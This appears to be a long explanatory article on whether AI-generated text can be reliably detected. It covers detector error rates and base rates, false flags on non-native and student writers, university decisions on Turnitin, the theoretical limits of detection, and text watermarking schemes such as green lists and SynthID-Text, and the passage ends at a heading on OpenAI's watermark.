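# Whether AI-Generated Text Can Be Reliably Detected, and How NIST GenAI Tested It

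## How detectors' errors are counted, and which writers they fall on

AI-text detection means deciding, from a piece of writing alone, whether a person or a language model produced it. A language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, writes by choosing one token (a word or piece of a word) after another. OpenAI released ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, and by March 2023 at least seven detectors were open to the public. Universities began using them to check coursework. Editors now screen submissions with them too, and some writers complain of false accusations (Johnston 2026, *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?*). Researchers, AI companies and universities still disagree about whether any detector is reliable, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has run its own tests in its NIST GenAI program.

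Much of the disagreement about detectors' reliability is about how to count their errors. A detector described as "95% accurate" can be one that almost never flags an honest writer, or one whose flags are mostly wrong because few of the texts it checks come from AI. The person reading a flag has little to go on besides the number. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) stresses that a plagiarism checker shows the passage a student copied, while a detector returns a score with no source document to check it against.

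### Where the score comes from

Some detectors are classifiers trained to distinguish texts known to be written by humans from texts known to be generated by machines. They work well on texts that resemble their training data, but often badly on others. In *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails*, Pudasaini, Lillis and colleagues (2026) built classifiers that scored near the top on two public benchmarks but did substantially worse on unfamiliar kinds of text. The most important features differed between the two benchmarks, so the classifiers had partly learned the quirks of a particular dataset.

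Other detectors need no training on labelled examples. They run the text through a language model and measure how predictable it was. The best-known measure is perplexity. Take the probability that the model gave each token in view of the tokens before it, average the negative logarithms over all N tokens, and exponentiate:

perplexity = exp( −(1/N) × Σ log P(tokenᵢ | earlier tokens) )

If the model gave every token a one-in-ten chance, the perplexity is 10. Models tend to pick likely tokens, so their output scores low, and this type of detector treats low perplexity as a sign that a machine wrote the text. Newer methods refine the idea, for instance by comparing the probabilities that two models assign, but they still start from how predictable the wording is. A person who writes plainly also produces predictable wording, so these detectors can mistake their writing for a machine's.

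The remaining approach is to plant a signal, called a watermark, in the text while the model writes, so that a matching test can find it later. This requires the cooperation of whoever runs the model.

### Two rates, a threshold and a base rate

However a detector scores texts, someone has to choose a threshold, the score above which it flags a text as AI-written. At a given threshold, the true positive rate is the share of AI-written texts that the detector correctly flags, and the false positive rate is the share of human-written texts that it wrongly flags. Lowering the threshold raises both. A vendor can therefore get a low false positive rate by raising the threshold and missing more AI-written texts, so neither rate is very informative without the other.

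Researchers often summarize a detector's performance across all possible thresholds with one figure, the AUC, which is the chance that the detector scores a random AI text above a random human text. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Two detectors with the same AUC can differ in how many human texts they must wrongly flag to catch AI texts. Suppose one detector ranks 80% of AI texts above every human text and scatters the other 20% randomly among the human ones. Its AUC is 0.9, and with a suitable threshold it catches 80% of AI texts without flagging any human text. Suppose another ranks 10% of human texts above every AI text and the rest below every AI text. Its AUC is also 0.9, but it cannot catch any AI text without flagging at least 10% of human texts.

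The last quantity is the base rate, the share of AI-written texts among all those being checked. It is a property of the texts rather than the detector, and how far to believe a flag depends on it.

OpenAI published both the detection rate and the false-positive rate of its own detector, which it launched on January 31, 2023, with the announcement *New AI classifier for indicating AI-written text* (2023). The detector was a language model that OpenAI had fine-tuned on pairs of human and AI texts about the same topic. On a "challenge set" of English texts, it caught 26% of the AI-written ones and wrongly flagged 9% of the human ones. OpenAI had already set the web version's threshold to keep false positives low.

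OpenAI called the classifier "very unreliable" below 1,000 characters, recommended it only for English, and warned that it could be confidently wrong on text unlike its training data. Editing AI-generated text could also defeat it. No classifier could tell whether a person or an AI wrote a list of the first 1,000 prime numbers, because the list would be the same either way. OpenAI also advised against using the tool as the primary basis for a decision.

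If 100 of 1,000 essays are by AI, the classifier flags 26 of them, along with 81 of the 900 human essays. About three in four of those 107 flags are therefore wrong. An essay that isn't flagged is only slightly less likely to be by AI, since 74 of the 893 unflagged essays are, or about 8%, compared with 10% of all the essays. If half the essays were by AI, a much smaller share of the same classifier's flags would be wrong.

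| AI-written essays per 1,000 | AI essays flagged | Human essays flagged | Share of flags that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33 | 9 | 87 | 91% |
| 100 | 26 | 81 | 76% |
| 500 | 130 | 45 | 26% |

The top row is plausible. Turnitin, whose plagiarism and AI-detection software many universities use, found that 3.3% of English-language submissions between April and August 2023 contained at least 80% AI writing. That figure includes the detector's own errors, and no institution has a clean way to measure its base rate. The rate has probably risen since then. *AI detectors and the fairness gap* (Do, 2026) cites a survey in which 12% of UK undergraduates put AI-generated text straight into their submissions in 2026, up from 3% in 2024, though these are shares of students rather than essays. A higher base rate makes each flag more likely to be correct, but reducing false positives helps more. At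 a base rate of 10%, if a classifier still caught only 26% of AI essays but flagged just 1% of human ones, about one in four of its flags would be wrong.

OpenAI withdrew the classifier on July 20, 2023, citing its "low rate of accuracy", and released no new version, according to the review *AI for scientific integrity*. The same review describes an outside test from 2023 that used answers to questions from 32 university courses. The classifier missed 49% of the AI texts in that test, so it caught about twice the share it had caught on OpenAI's harder set. A detector's error rates depend on the texts as well as the tool, and who wrote the texts matters as much as their topics.

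### The 2023 finding on non-native writers

The best-known evidence on which writers are wrongly flagged came out while OpenAI's classifier was still online. *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers* (Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, *Patterns*, 2023) tested seven public detectors on 91 essays written for the TOEFL, a test of English for non-native speakers. All the essays dated from 2020 or earlier, so every flag was an error. The average false positive rate was 61.3% on these essays, compared with about 5% on 88 essays by US eighth-graders. All seven detectors flagged 18 of the TOEFL essays, and 89 of the 91 were flagged by at least one detector.

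False-positive rates this high make a detector's flags unreliable at any plausible share of AI-written essays. If such writers had written the 900 human essays in the earlier pile of 1,000, about 85% of the detector's flags would be wrong, even if it caught all 100 AI essays.

Liang and colleagues attributed the false positives to low perplexity. People writing in a second language tend to use a narrower range of words and constructions, which makes their text easy for a language model to predict, and the 18 essays that every detector flagged did have lower perplexity than the rest. To test this explanation, the group asked ChatGPT to make the TOEFL essays' vocabulary sound more native, and the average false positive rate fell to about 12%. When they had it simplify the US pupils' essays, the rate there rose to about 57%. This is decent evidence that word choice was driving the scores, but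 it is imperfect because the edited essays were no longer purely human.

The gap is far too wide to be chance, but the 91 essays all came from one Chinese educational forum, and the comparison group differed in age, country and assignment as well as in mother tongue. Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small and noted that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2, a language model from 2019. The tool they listed as OpenAI's was the company's older GPT-2 detector, not the classifier launched in January 2023. They did not test Turnitin, and partly for that reason *Contra generative AI detection in higher education assessments* (2023), which otherwise opposes detectors in universities, judged the evidence of bias insufficient. The 61.3% is best read as a measurement of early-2023 tools on one kind of essay.

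### What later tests found

Later tests have reused the same essays. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) tested them with Plagramme, a commercial detector, which flagged 23.1% of the TOEFL essays and none of the US ones. The gap is still large, but the TOEFL rate is much lower than in 2023, when the best of the seven detectors flagged 48%. GPTZero, which sells one of the original seven detectors, reports that its version 5.0 flags none of the 91 TOEFL essays. However, the essays have been online for years, so a vendor can tune a detector until it passes them, and zero false positives on 91 texts cannot rule out an actual false-positive rate of around 3%.

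Al Ali and colleagues also found evidence against the perplexity explanation. They measured entropy, the logarithm of perplexity, and confirmed that the TOEFL essays were more predictable than the American ones, with average entropies corresponding to perplexities of roughly 12 and 20. Yet Plagramme's scores on these essays had almost no correlation with entropy, so something else must explain the remaining false positives. In Czech, non-native writers' essays were *less* predictable than those of native pupils, probably because grammatical errors raise entropy more than a small vocabulary lowers it, and Czech grammar leaves many chances for error. Plagramme flagged 2% of the non-native Czech essays and 1% of the native ones, a difference well within chance, so a bias measured in English need not carry over to other languages.

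The most reassuring result is for long papers. *Who wrote this?* (Van Vlasselaer, Van Droogenbroeck and Spruyt, 2026) tested Turnitin, GPTZero, Copyleaks and Pangram on 160 of them. The human papers were by graduate students who were not native speakers of English. Three of the four tools produced no false positives, according to a summary of the study in the training module *A flag is not a verdict*. The fourth, GPTZero, attributed between 1% and 5% of each human paper to AI, which few teachers would treat as an accusation.

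Only 40 of the 160 papers were wholly human, and zero errors in 40 is compatible with a true false positive rate of up to about 7%. The study had no comparison group of native writers, so it measures how often non-native writers were falsely flagged, but not whether they were flagged more often than native writers. Some of the detectors' caution also meant missing AI text, as Turnitin gave none of the 40 wholly AI-generated papers a score of 20% or more. Still, a detector with a false positive rate anywhere near 61% would have flagged about two dozen of the human papers, and none of the four detectors came close to that.

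Length may be part of the reason. According to *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated*, Turnitin reported after the 2023 study that it found a significant difference between native and non-native writers only in texts under 300 words, the minimum length it recommends. Turnitin was assessing its own product, but the result fits the contrast between exam essays and graduate papers.

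The gap between English learners and other writers keeps appearing in tests on school essays. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four open detectors on about 4,000 essays by pupils still learning English and 4,000 by other pupils. Desklib, the best of the four on these essays, had a recall of 77% on the learners' essays and 85% on the others'. If recall here means the share of human essays classified as human, as the paper's discussion implies, the false positive rates were 23% and 15%, both far too high for disciplinary use. The other three detectors also did worse on learners' essays, by two to six percentage points. *Identifying Bias in Machine-generated Text Detection* (Stowe, Afanaseva and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 systems. According to a summary by Pindrop, the researchers' employer, most of them flagged English learners' essays more often, though the effect was usually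 small and varied a good deal between systems.

The choice of detector can matter more than any of this. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) ran 13 publicly available detectors, at their default settings, on academic manuscripts that non-native authors had sent to a professional editing company between 2018 and 2022, before ChatGPT could have written them. Binoculars flagged almost none of the manuscripts. RoBERTa, a trained classifier, flagged 93%, and the simplest detectors, which measure how predictable the text is, flagged nearly all of them. A rate near 100% mostly shows that the default threshold is useless for academic prose. A better threshold might make some of these tools usable, but a lecturer who downloads a free detector gets the default.

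Park and colleagues compared each manuscript with a version revised by a native-speaking editor, which held author and content fixed. Editing lowered false positives from 16.7% to 7.6% for a classifier called MAGE, but raised them from 25.2% to 31.6% for Fast-DetectGPT, which works from a language model's probabilities. A simple penalty on non-native English would not explain both results. The detectors were responding to style, but they differed in which styles they classified as machine-written. The study included no commercial detectors and no manuscripts that native speakers wrote from scratch, and one of its authors works for the editing company.

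Many second-language writers now use ChatGPT for this polishing, which makes it harder to say what counts as an error. *Response to “ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and artificial intelligence detection”* (Shue, Jairath and Hu, 2025) describes a study of letters to a dermatology journal by authors from the US and three Asian countries. *ChatGPT-polished scientific writing and AI detection* (Du and Koga, 2025) reports that detectors classed 97% to 100% of the originals as human. After ChatGPT had polished the letters for readability, detectors marked 75% to 85% as AI-generated, whatever the authors' language background. In 2023, using ChatGPT had helped the TOEFL writers avoid being flagged, but in this test it got most of the letters flagged. Whether those flags are false depends on what help the rules allow, which a detector cannot determine.

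### What universities did with the numbers

Turnitin says its false positive rate is below 1% per document. Several universities have multiplied that rate by the number of papers they check and been concerned by the result. Vanderbilt University, one of the first, had run about 75,000 papers through Turnitin in a year. It estimated that a 1% rate meant about 750 wrongly flagged papers, and switched the detector off in August 2023.

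Washington State University reached the same decision in February 2026. Davis (2026), the university's vice provost, explained why in a memo to instructors, *Cancellation of Turnitin AI Detection software and the Use of AI Detectors*. Turnitin had analysed 148,547 assessments there in the fall of 2024, so even a 1% false-positive rate would mean about 1,485 wrong flags. Davis added that other studies had found higher rates for neurodivergent students and those with English as a second language, and that students could not see the detector's report before their instructors did. He listed six other research universities that had banned the detector's use in misconduct cases, including Berkeley, Michigan State and the University of Washington.

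The figure of 1,485 wrong flags is a projection, and nobody at the university counted actual ones. It treats all 148,547 assessments as human-written, which makes it slightly too high even if the 1% is right. If the 1% is wrong for some groups of students, the figure could be much too low. The memo also reports that 33% of actual hearing-board cases about inappropriate AI use between 2023 and 2025 ended in a finding of "not responsible" because the instructor's only evidence was a detector's output. These findings do not show that the students wrote their own work.

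British cases show a similar pattern. The ombudsman for higher education in England and Wales published four case summaries about alleged AI misconduct in July 2025. *Catching the wrong students* (2026), from the UK higher-education think tank HEPI, notes that three of them involved international or second-language students. The ombudsman upheld three of the four complaints at least in part. In one case it found that the university had never considered whether Turnitin's detector might be less reliable for non-native speakers.

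The Washington State University Faculty Senate's *Meeting Minutes* (2026) record a faculty concern, raised at a meeting the day after the memo, that many instructors had found the tool useful for a first look and that the administration had consulted them too little. Davis replied that Turnitin had until then bundled AI detection with its plagiarism checker, so the university could not have disabled detection sooner. The university is keeping the plagiarism checker and its older rule that no detector may be the sole support for a misconduct case.

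## The argument that detection must fail as models improve

The error rates above are for particular detectors, and a better detector might not make the same errors. In March 2023, five computer scientists at the University of Maryland argued in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* that building better detectors would eventually stop helping (Sadasivan, Kumar et al., 2023). They proved a limit that applies to every possible detector and concluded that, against a good enough language model, even the best detector would do only slightly better than guessing. The proof is sound, but the conclusion also depends on assumptions about how models develop and how people use detectors, and those have held up less well.

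### The theorem

The limit depends on how much human and AI writing overlap. Human writers and a language model each have some probability of producing any given passage. The total variation distance (TV) between these two probability distributions is the largest difference between their probabilities for the same set of passages. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if no passage could come from both.

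Suppose the only texts are three greetings. People write "Hello" 50% of the time, "Hi" 30% and "Dear all" 20%, while the model writes them 70%, 20% and 10% of the time. "Hello" is the only greeting the model writes more often than people do, and the gap is 20 percentage points, so TV is 0.2. A detector that flags every "Hello" catches 70% of the model's greetings and wrongly flags 50% of people's. No other rule has a bigger difference between those two rates.

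The same reasoning covers real text. However a detector works inside, once someone sets its threshold it divides all possible passages into those it flags and those it doesn't. The true and false positive rates are the probabilities that AI and human passages land in the flagged set, so they cannot differ by more than TV:

true positive rate ≤ false positive rate + TV

Plotting the true positive rate against the false positive rate at every threshold gives a curve, and the AUC is the area under it. The inequality keeps this curve below a line that starts at height TV and rises until it reaches 1. The area under that line is the theorem's ceiling:

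AUC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

| TV | Highest possible AUC | Most AI text a detector can catch at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.595 | 11% |
| 0.5 | 0.875 | 51% |
| 0.9 | 0.995 | 91% |

More training data or computing power cannot raise a detector's AUC above these ceilings, and even the best detector for a given pair of distributions often falls short of them. For the three greetings, the ceiling is 0.68, but the best achievable AUC is about 0.61.

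The right-hand column matters more to someone accused of cheating. Sadasivan and colleagues consider a detector for plagiarism cases that must catch more than 90% of AI texts while flagging under 1% of human ones. No detector can do this if the TV is 0.89, even though the AUC can still be as high as 0.994.

### From the theorem to the forecast

Sadasivan and colleagues turn the theorem into a forecast by assuming that as models advance, they imitate human text more closely and TV shrinks. The theorem itself doesn't address progress over time. Watermarked text is an exception to the assumption, because a watermark is designed to push the two distributions apart. They call the assumption intuitive but hard to check, because there are too many possible passages to estimate the probability of each.

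They offered two experiments to support it. The first used an artificial language in which every text was three tokens long, so they could calculate TV exactly. They trained small neural networks on 20,000 of these texts, and larger networks produced output closer to the original. The second compared four sizes of GPT-2 with WebText, the collection of web pages OpenAI had used to train it. To make the counting feasible, they sorted all tokens into five groups and compared sequences of these groups. The estimated TV fell as the model grew, at every sequence length they tried.

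This is weak evidence for a claim about chatbots. Both experiments measure how well a model imitates its own training text. Chatbots are trained further to be helpful and accurate, which doesn't require them to sound like a random person on the web, so they can become far more capable while their style stays recognizable. Sorting tokens into five groups also discards most of the information a detector could use. This grouping can lower TV but can't raise it, so a low estimate doesn't show that the full texts are hard to tell apart.

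Two more premises of the forecast are that whoever runs the detector has only one passage to judge from and that "human text" is a single distribution.

### What more text changes

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, from the same department, replied in April 2023 with *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*. They accepted the inequality but pointed out that TV depends on how much text the detector is given.

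Suppose that a certain turn of phrase appears in 55% of AI passages and 45% of human ones, and that they are otherwise alike. TV is then 0.1, and a detector that looks for the phrase is barely useful on one passage. But suppose it has many independent passages, all from the same source, and flags the source if more than half of them contain the phrase:

| Passages from the source | AI sources caught | Human sources wrongly flagged |
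|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% |
| 101 | 84% | 16% |
| 401 | 98% | 2% |
| 1,001 | 99.9% | 0.1% |

Chakraborty and colleagues showed that this happens whenever TV is above zero. As the number of independent passages grows, the TV between the two whole collections approaches 1 exponentially fast. The number of passages n that a detector needs to reach a given AUC grows as

n ∼ (1/TV²) × log(1/(1 − AUC))

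so halving TV quadruples the amount of text. Passages from a single document help less than this, because they share a topic and repeat one another. An extended version of the formula adds a term for that dependence, which increases with the number of passages on the same topic.

Their experiments, on models of the time such as GPT-2 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, are consistent with this. On news articles and Wikipedia paragraphs, existing detectors had an AUC of around 0.5 on the shortest texts and around 0.9 on the longest. A simple classifier improved from 0.73 with one passage to 0.97 with two. That jump looks too large, because if the classifier's scores followed bell curves, a second independent passage would raise its AUC only to about 0.81. Something else in the set-up probably helped.

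The two Maryland results are compatible. If a model's writing differs at all from human writing, enough text will reveal the difference, but for any fixed length of text, a model could in principle come close enough to human writing to go undetected. Detection is therefore easier for a platform that can collect hundreds of posts from a suspected bot than for a lecturer with one short essay. The lecturer could add the student's other essays, but that helps only if the same author, human or machine, wrote them all.

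### Estimating a share without trusting single verdicts

Researchers can also estimate how much of a large collection of texts is AI-written without deciding which ones are. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (October 2026), Visokay, Pan and colleagues ran detectors on 5.1 million pages from 71 snapshots of the web between January 2019 and August 2026, and estimated that about 24% of pages in the latest snapshot contained AI-generated or AI-edited text.

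The detectors make mistakes, but if their error rates are known, simple arithmetic can correct for them. The share of pages that a detector flags is made up of correct flags on AI pages and wrong flags on human pages. Solving for the true share gives

true share = (flagged share − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If a detector catches 80% of AI pages, wrongly flags 10% of human ones, and flags 27% of a million pages overall, the formula gives a true AI share of 24%. That estimate is right even though more than a quarter of the flags are wrong and nobody can tell which ones.

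Visokay and colleagues applied the same idea with a more elaborate statistical model. They used old pages, almost none of which could be AI-written, to estimate how often each detector flags human text, and labelled benchmarks to estimate how much AI text it misses. They let the error rates vary with language, text length and type of website. For the years before ChatGPT, the corrected estimate was well below the raw share of flagged pages.

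Their 95% interval for August 2026 runs from 22.9% to 24.4%, but it is that narrow only if their model of the errors is right. People may have picked up AI phrasing since 2022, which would make detectors flag more human-written pages than they used to. The model allows error rates to shift over time, but there is no large set of recent web pages known to be human-written to check it against.

A university could use this method to estimate the base rate of AI-generated essays, which it usually doesn't know, by calibrating a detector on essays written before ChatGPT. The estimate could not be used to determine whether any individual student had used AI.

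### Human writing is not one distribution

*Towards Possibilities & Impossibilities of AI-generated Text Detection* (Ghosal, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023), a survey of the field by some of the same Maryland researchers, calls it unrealistic to treat all human text as one "monolithic" distribution, as the forecast does.

The theorem doesn't need that assumption. Sadasivan and colleagues point out in the revised version of their paper that it holds for any two distributions, such as one person's writing and the output of a model trained to imitate that person. The variety of human writing also doesn't always help the detector. Suppose 95% of writers never produce anything the model would, and the other 5% write exactly like it. The TV between the model and the whole population is 0.95, and a detector can catch every AI text at a false positive rate of 5%, but only by flagging everything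 the 5% write. Real groups are not so extreme, though the 2023 results on non-native writers showed a similar pattern, with a tolerable error rate for one group and a terrible one for another.

Variety does help a judge who knows how a particular person writes. Some models can now identify a surprising number of people from their writing. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author*, gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 more than 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. It correctly named the reviewer for 55% of them from the text alone, with no list of candidates. The model could not have memorized the reviews, because they had never been public, but it drew on what the reviewers discussed as well as on their style.

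### The forecast against the results of 2026

Desai and colleagues, a team led from the University of Maryland, also tested how well current systems tell human from AI text. They pooled 36,427 documents from 24 datasets, including student essays, news, fiction and peer reviews. They asked ten general-purpose language models to judge each document, without web access or example texts, and compared them with trained detectors such as the commercial Pangram 4.1. Four of the results for prose:

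| System | Fully AI texts caught | English human texts wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 97% | 0.01% (1 of 9,687) |
| Pangram 4.1 | 97% | 0% (none of 9,687) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 99% | 0.10% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash (open-weight) | 93% | 2.15% |

If one essay in ten were written by AI, and Gemini 4 Carbon did as well on essays as it did here, about one in a thousand of its flags would be wrong, compared with three in four for OpenAI's 2023 classifier. The human-written English texts appear to include some 650 essays by learners of English. If so, Carbon wrongly flagged at most one of those essays, and Pangram flagged none.

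General-purpose models acquired this ability quickly. On a smaller sample of 860 documents, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, judged the prose correctly 55% of the time, when always answering "human" would have scored 50%. GPT-5.2, from December 2025, reached 75%, and Claude Fable 5.2, from November 2026, reached 94%. Across 61 models, accuracy at judging both prose and ideas had a correlation of 0.94 with general capability. The 2023 forecast considered how better models would help generated text evade detection, but so far they have helped detection more.

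None of this contradicts the theorem. Its basic inequality implies that TV is at least the true positive rate minus the false positive rate. Carbon caught 97.3% of the AI texts and wrongly flagged about 0.3% of all the human ones, including those outside the English set. The TV between the two collections must therefore be about 0.97 or more, and the theorem permits an AUC above 0.999 at that value. The mistake was assuming that more advanced models would by now write almost indistinguishably from people. Their prose is recognizable enough that Claude Opus 5.5 could name the company behind 98% of texts by models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

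TV could still shrink if developers or users tried to reduce it, for example by rewording the output. Few of the AI texts in this test seem to have been written to avoid detection. In one dataset, models imitated real authors, but that dataset supplied only 297 of the 16,149 fully AI texts.

Since most of the datasets are public, the models may have seen some of the documents in training. Desai and colleagues checked this with 200 stories from after the models' training cutoffs, and accuracy was at most 3.4% lower than on the older fiction. Carbon flagged 0.5% of 812 recent news articles that Pangram had classed as human. That is far above 0.01%, but nobody knows for certain who wrote those articles, so some of the flags may be correct.

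The false positive figures exclude all non-English text and some unreliable web data because the team suspected contamination from machine translation. Carbon's results on the full set imply that it flagged somewhat under 2% of the roughly 2,000 excluded human documents. Some of those may contain machine output, so the false positive rate in other languages remains unclear.

One of the paper's authors works at Pangram Labs and another at Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini, so the makers of two systems in the table were involved in the test. This probably doesn't explain the main result, because Anthropic's model scored similarly.

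The weakest results were for text in which a person supplied the ideas and a model wrote or polished the prose. Carbon recognized the prose as AI-written in 81% of these 8,539 documents. Part of the shortfall comes from the labels, which count any text a model has processed as AI prose. In the lightest edits from one dataset, the model had changed a median of 2% of the words. Pangram calls a text AI-assisted only when the edits exceed a threshold, so Desai and colleagues did not score it on these documents.

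## Watermarks as a way to make AI text detectable

The best possible accuracy of detection depends on how much AI text differs from human text, and the company that runs a model can deliberately increase that difference. A watermark does this by shifting the model's word choices in a pattern that readers don't notice but a matching test can detect. The test doesn't depend on a recognizable style, so it could keep working even if models learned to write exactly like people.

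### The green-list scheme

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), also at the University of Maryland, published the best-known design in January 2023 in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*. A language model normally gives every token in its vocabulary a score, converts the scores into probabilities, and picks the next token at random according to those probabilities. The watermark changes this as follows:

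1. A hash function turns the previous token into a number, which seeds a random number generator.
2. The generator splits the vocabulary at random into a green list, which holds a share γ of all tokens, and a red list, which holds the rest.
3. The program adds a small bonus, δ, to the score of every green token.
4. The model converts the scores into probabilities and picks a token as usual.

The same previous token always produces the same split, so anyone who knows the hash function and the random number generator can rebuild the lists from the text and count the green tokens without access to the model or the prompt.

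A person who doesn't know the lists will use green tokens about as often as chance predicts. The detector measures how far the count exceeds that:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1−γ))

T is the number of tokens in the text, G is the number of green tokens, and γ is the fraction of the vocabulary on the green list. The numerator is how far G exceeds its expected value, and the denominator is the standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation.

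With γ = 0.5, a human text of 200 tokens should contain about 100 green tokens, with a standard deviation of about 7. A text with 140 has a z of about 5.7, which human writing would reach roughly once in 100 million texts. In a 20-token text, the same 70% share is 14 green tokens against an expected 10, which gives a z of only 1.8. About 6% of human texts of that length would have at least 14, so the test can't reliably distinguish such a short watermarked text from human writing.

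### False positives and predictable text

Kirchenbauer and colleagues mostly use a threshold of z = 4, which implies a false positive rate of about 3 in 100,000. At that rate, Washington State University's 148,547 assessments would have produced about five false positives, compared with 1,485 at a 1% rate. The rate also shouldn't depend on who wrote the text, because the green lists are random. A second-language writer with a small vocabulary is no more likely to use green tokens than anyone else. Low perplexity, the suspected cause of the false positives on TOEFL essays in 2023, doesn't raise the z-score.

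*Watermarking Diffusion Language Models* (2025) notes that z-scores are imprecise and lead to more false positives in practice than expected. This is partly because the z-score formula approximates the count of green tokens with a bell curve. For 14 greens in 20 tokens, the curve gives a false positive rate of 3.7%, while the exact figure is 5.8%. Repetition can also cause false positives. If "Obama" happens to be green after "Barack", a human-written article that uses the full name 50 times gets 50 greens from one coincidence. The detector can avoid this by counting each pair of tokens only once.

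Predictable text causes the opposite error, a missed watermark, because the bonus has little effect when one token is far more likely than the rest. The main experiments set δ to 2, which multiplies the odds of a green token by about 7.4. If the model is evenly split between a green token and a red one, the bonus raises the green token's chance to 88%. But if the model gives "Obama" a 99.9% chance after "Barack", and "Obama" is red, the bonus only reduces that chance to 99.3%. This protects the quality of the text. A simpler version of the scheme, which banned red tokens outright, would have made the name impossible to write. But it also means that a passage made up mostly of predictable tokens carries almost no signal.

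Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested the scheme on 200-token continuations of news articles by OPT-1.3B, a small language model from 2022. The outputs averaged about 160 green tokens, and 98.4% of the outputs passed the threshold. Most of the outputs that the detector missed were predictable texts, often near-copies of human writing that the model had memorized. The detector caught all of the 375 outputs, out of 500, with the most varied word choices.

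### Rewording and imitation

In their March 2023 paper, Sadasivan and colleagues objected that rewording a watermarked text makes it much less likely to be detected, and that other people can imitate a watermark to get human writing flagged as AI-generated.

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues replied in June 2023 with *On the Reliability of Watermarks for Large Language Models*. They argued that rewording usually leaves fragments of the original, and that even a faint excess of green tokens becomes detectable in a long enough text. If each token is a fraction ε more likely to be green than chance predicts, the number of tokens needed to reach a given z is

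T = z²(1−γ) / (ε²γ)

With γ = 0.5 and a threshold of 4, that works out as follows:

| Share of green tokens after rewording | Tokens needed |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100 |
| 60% | 400 |
| 55% | 1,600 |
| 52% | 10,000 |

As with Chakraborty and colleagues' formula, halving the signal quadruples the amount of text needed. The figures are also a little low, since at these lengths the average text only just reaches the threshold and about half would fall short.

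The group asked 14 graduate students to reword watermarked answers to remove the watermark while keeping the meaning, and offered gift certificates for the best rewrites. At a false positive rate of 1 in 100,000, the watermark in their rewrites became detectable after about 800 tokens on average, or roughly 600 words. When GPT-3.5 or a specialized paraphrasing model did the rewording, the AUC was above 0.85 at 200 tokens and above 0.9 at 600, compared with more than 0.999 for untouched text. Pasting watermarked passages into a longer human document also diluted the signal, so the group used a detector that searches for the stretch of text with the highest z-score instead of scoring the whole document.

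The reply is convincing for long texts that someone has reworded once, but much weaker for a short essay. Kirchenbauer and colleagues also conceded that someone motivated enough can break a watermark. GPT-3.5 is also a poor substitute for the models people can now use for rewording.

They offered only a partial defense against imitation, which was to seed the lists with several earlier tokens instead of one. This makes the lists harder for an outsider to work out. If someone did imitate the mark, a stricter threshold might not help, because the rate of 3 in 100,000 covers only chance matches, and a good imitation would give a human text a high z.

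### What a mark or its absence proves

A watermark can identify text only from models that use it. Anthropic began watermarking the text of new Claude models in August 2026, and its article *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) explains that Anthropic's key can only indicate how likely it is that Claude was involved. The key can't be used to show that a person wrote a text, or that another company's model did, since other companies use different keys and sometimes different methods. Anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer controls how it picks tokens and can leave the watermark out. Text with no detectable watermark may therefore have been written by a person, come from a model without a watermark, or be too short or too heavily edited for the test.

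A detected watermark shows that the model chose many of the words, but not where the ideas came from. According to Anthropic, text that Claude only proofread may contain too few of its word choices to register, while a translation by Claude carries the mark because Claude chose every word. A student who writes an essay in Chinese and has Claude translate it could therefore be flagged just like one who had Claude write the whole essay. Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) raised the same concern about press releases that people write themselves and then have Claude clean up or translate.

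### SynthID-Text, in Gemini and now Claude

Google was the first large company to put a text watermark into a consumer product. It announced the method, SynthID-Text, in May 2024 in Google DeepMind's *Watermarking AI-generated text and video with SynthID*, and its chatbot Gemini has used it since that year. A paper in *Nature* described the method in full later in 2024.

The green-list bonus slightly changes how often the model uses each word. SynthID-Text has a mode that avoids this, which *Watermarks Without Verification* (Nemecek, Chaudhary and Ayday, 2026) describes. The model draws several candidate tokens from its usual probabilities. A secret key, combined with the preceding tokens, gives each candidate a pseudorandom number, and the model picks a token through a knockout tournament in which the higher number wins each match. The detector recalculates these numbers for a text and averages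 them. The average is higher for watermarked text.

In a sentence about the weather, the next word might be equally likely to be "overcast" or "grey", and the key might give "overcast" the higher number. If the model draws two candidates, both will be "grey" a quarter of the time. Otherwise "overcast" wins, so the model writes it 75% of the time. In another sentence, the preceding words are different and the key may give "grey" the higher number, so overall each word still appears half the time. The text looks statistically normal to anyone without the key, but the key's holder can see that the model tends to choose words with higher numbers. Where only one word fits, the candidates are all the same, so the tournament adds no detectable signal.

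Google compared ratings of about 20 million Gemini responses with and without the watermark and found no loss of quality in this mode, according to a summary by Nature Asia. A second mode sacrifices some quality to make the watermark easier to detect. Nemecek and colleagues ran the open-source version on two open-weight models and found that it changed the prose no more than a different random seed would. On programming tasks, the watermark lowered the share of correct answers by three percentage points on one model and had no measurable effect on the other. The detector performed close to chance on the marked code, as expected, since code leaves a model few choices about what to write next.

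Claude uses a version of SynthID-Text. As of early December 2026, Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* lists text watermarks for 19 models, including older ones such as Claude Opus 3. Six of the older models may not carry the mark reliably if a developer changes certain settings for how the model picks words.

### OpenAI's watermark, withheld and then released

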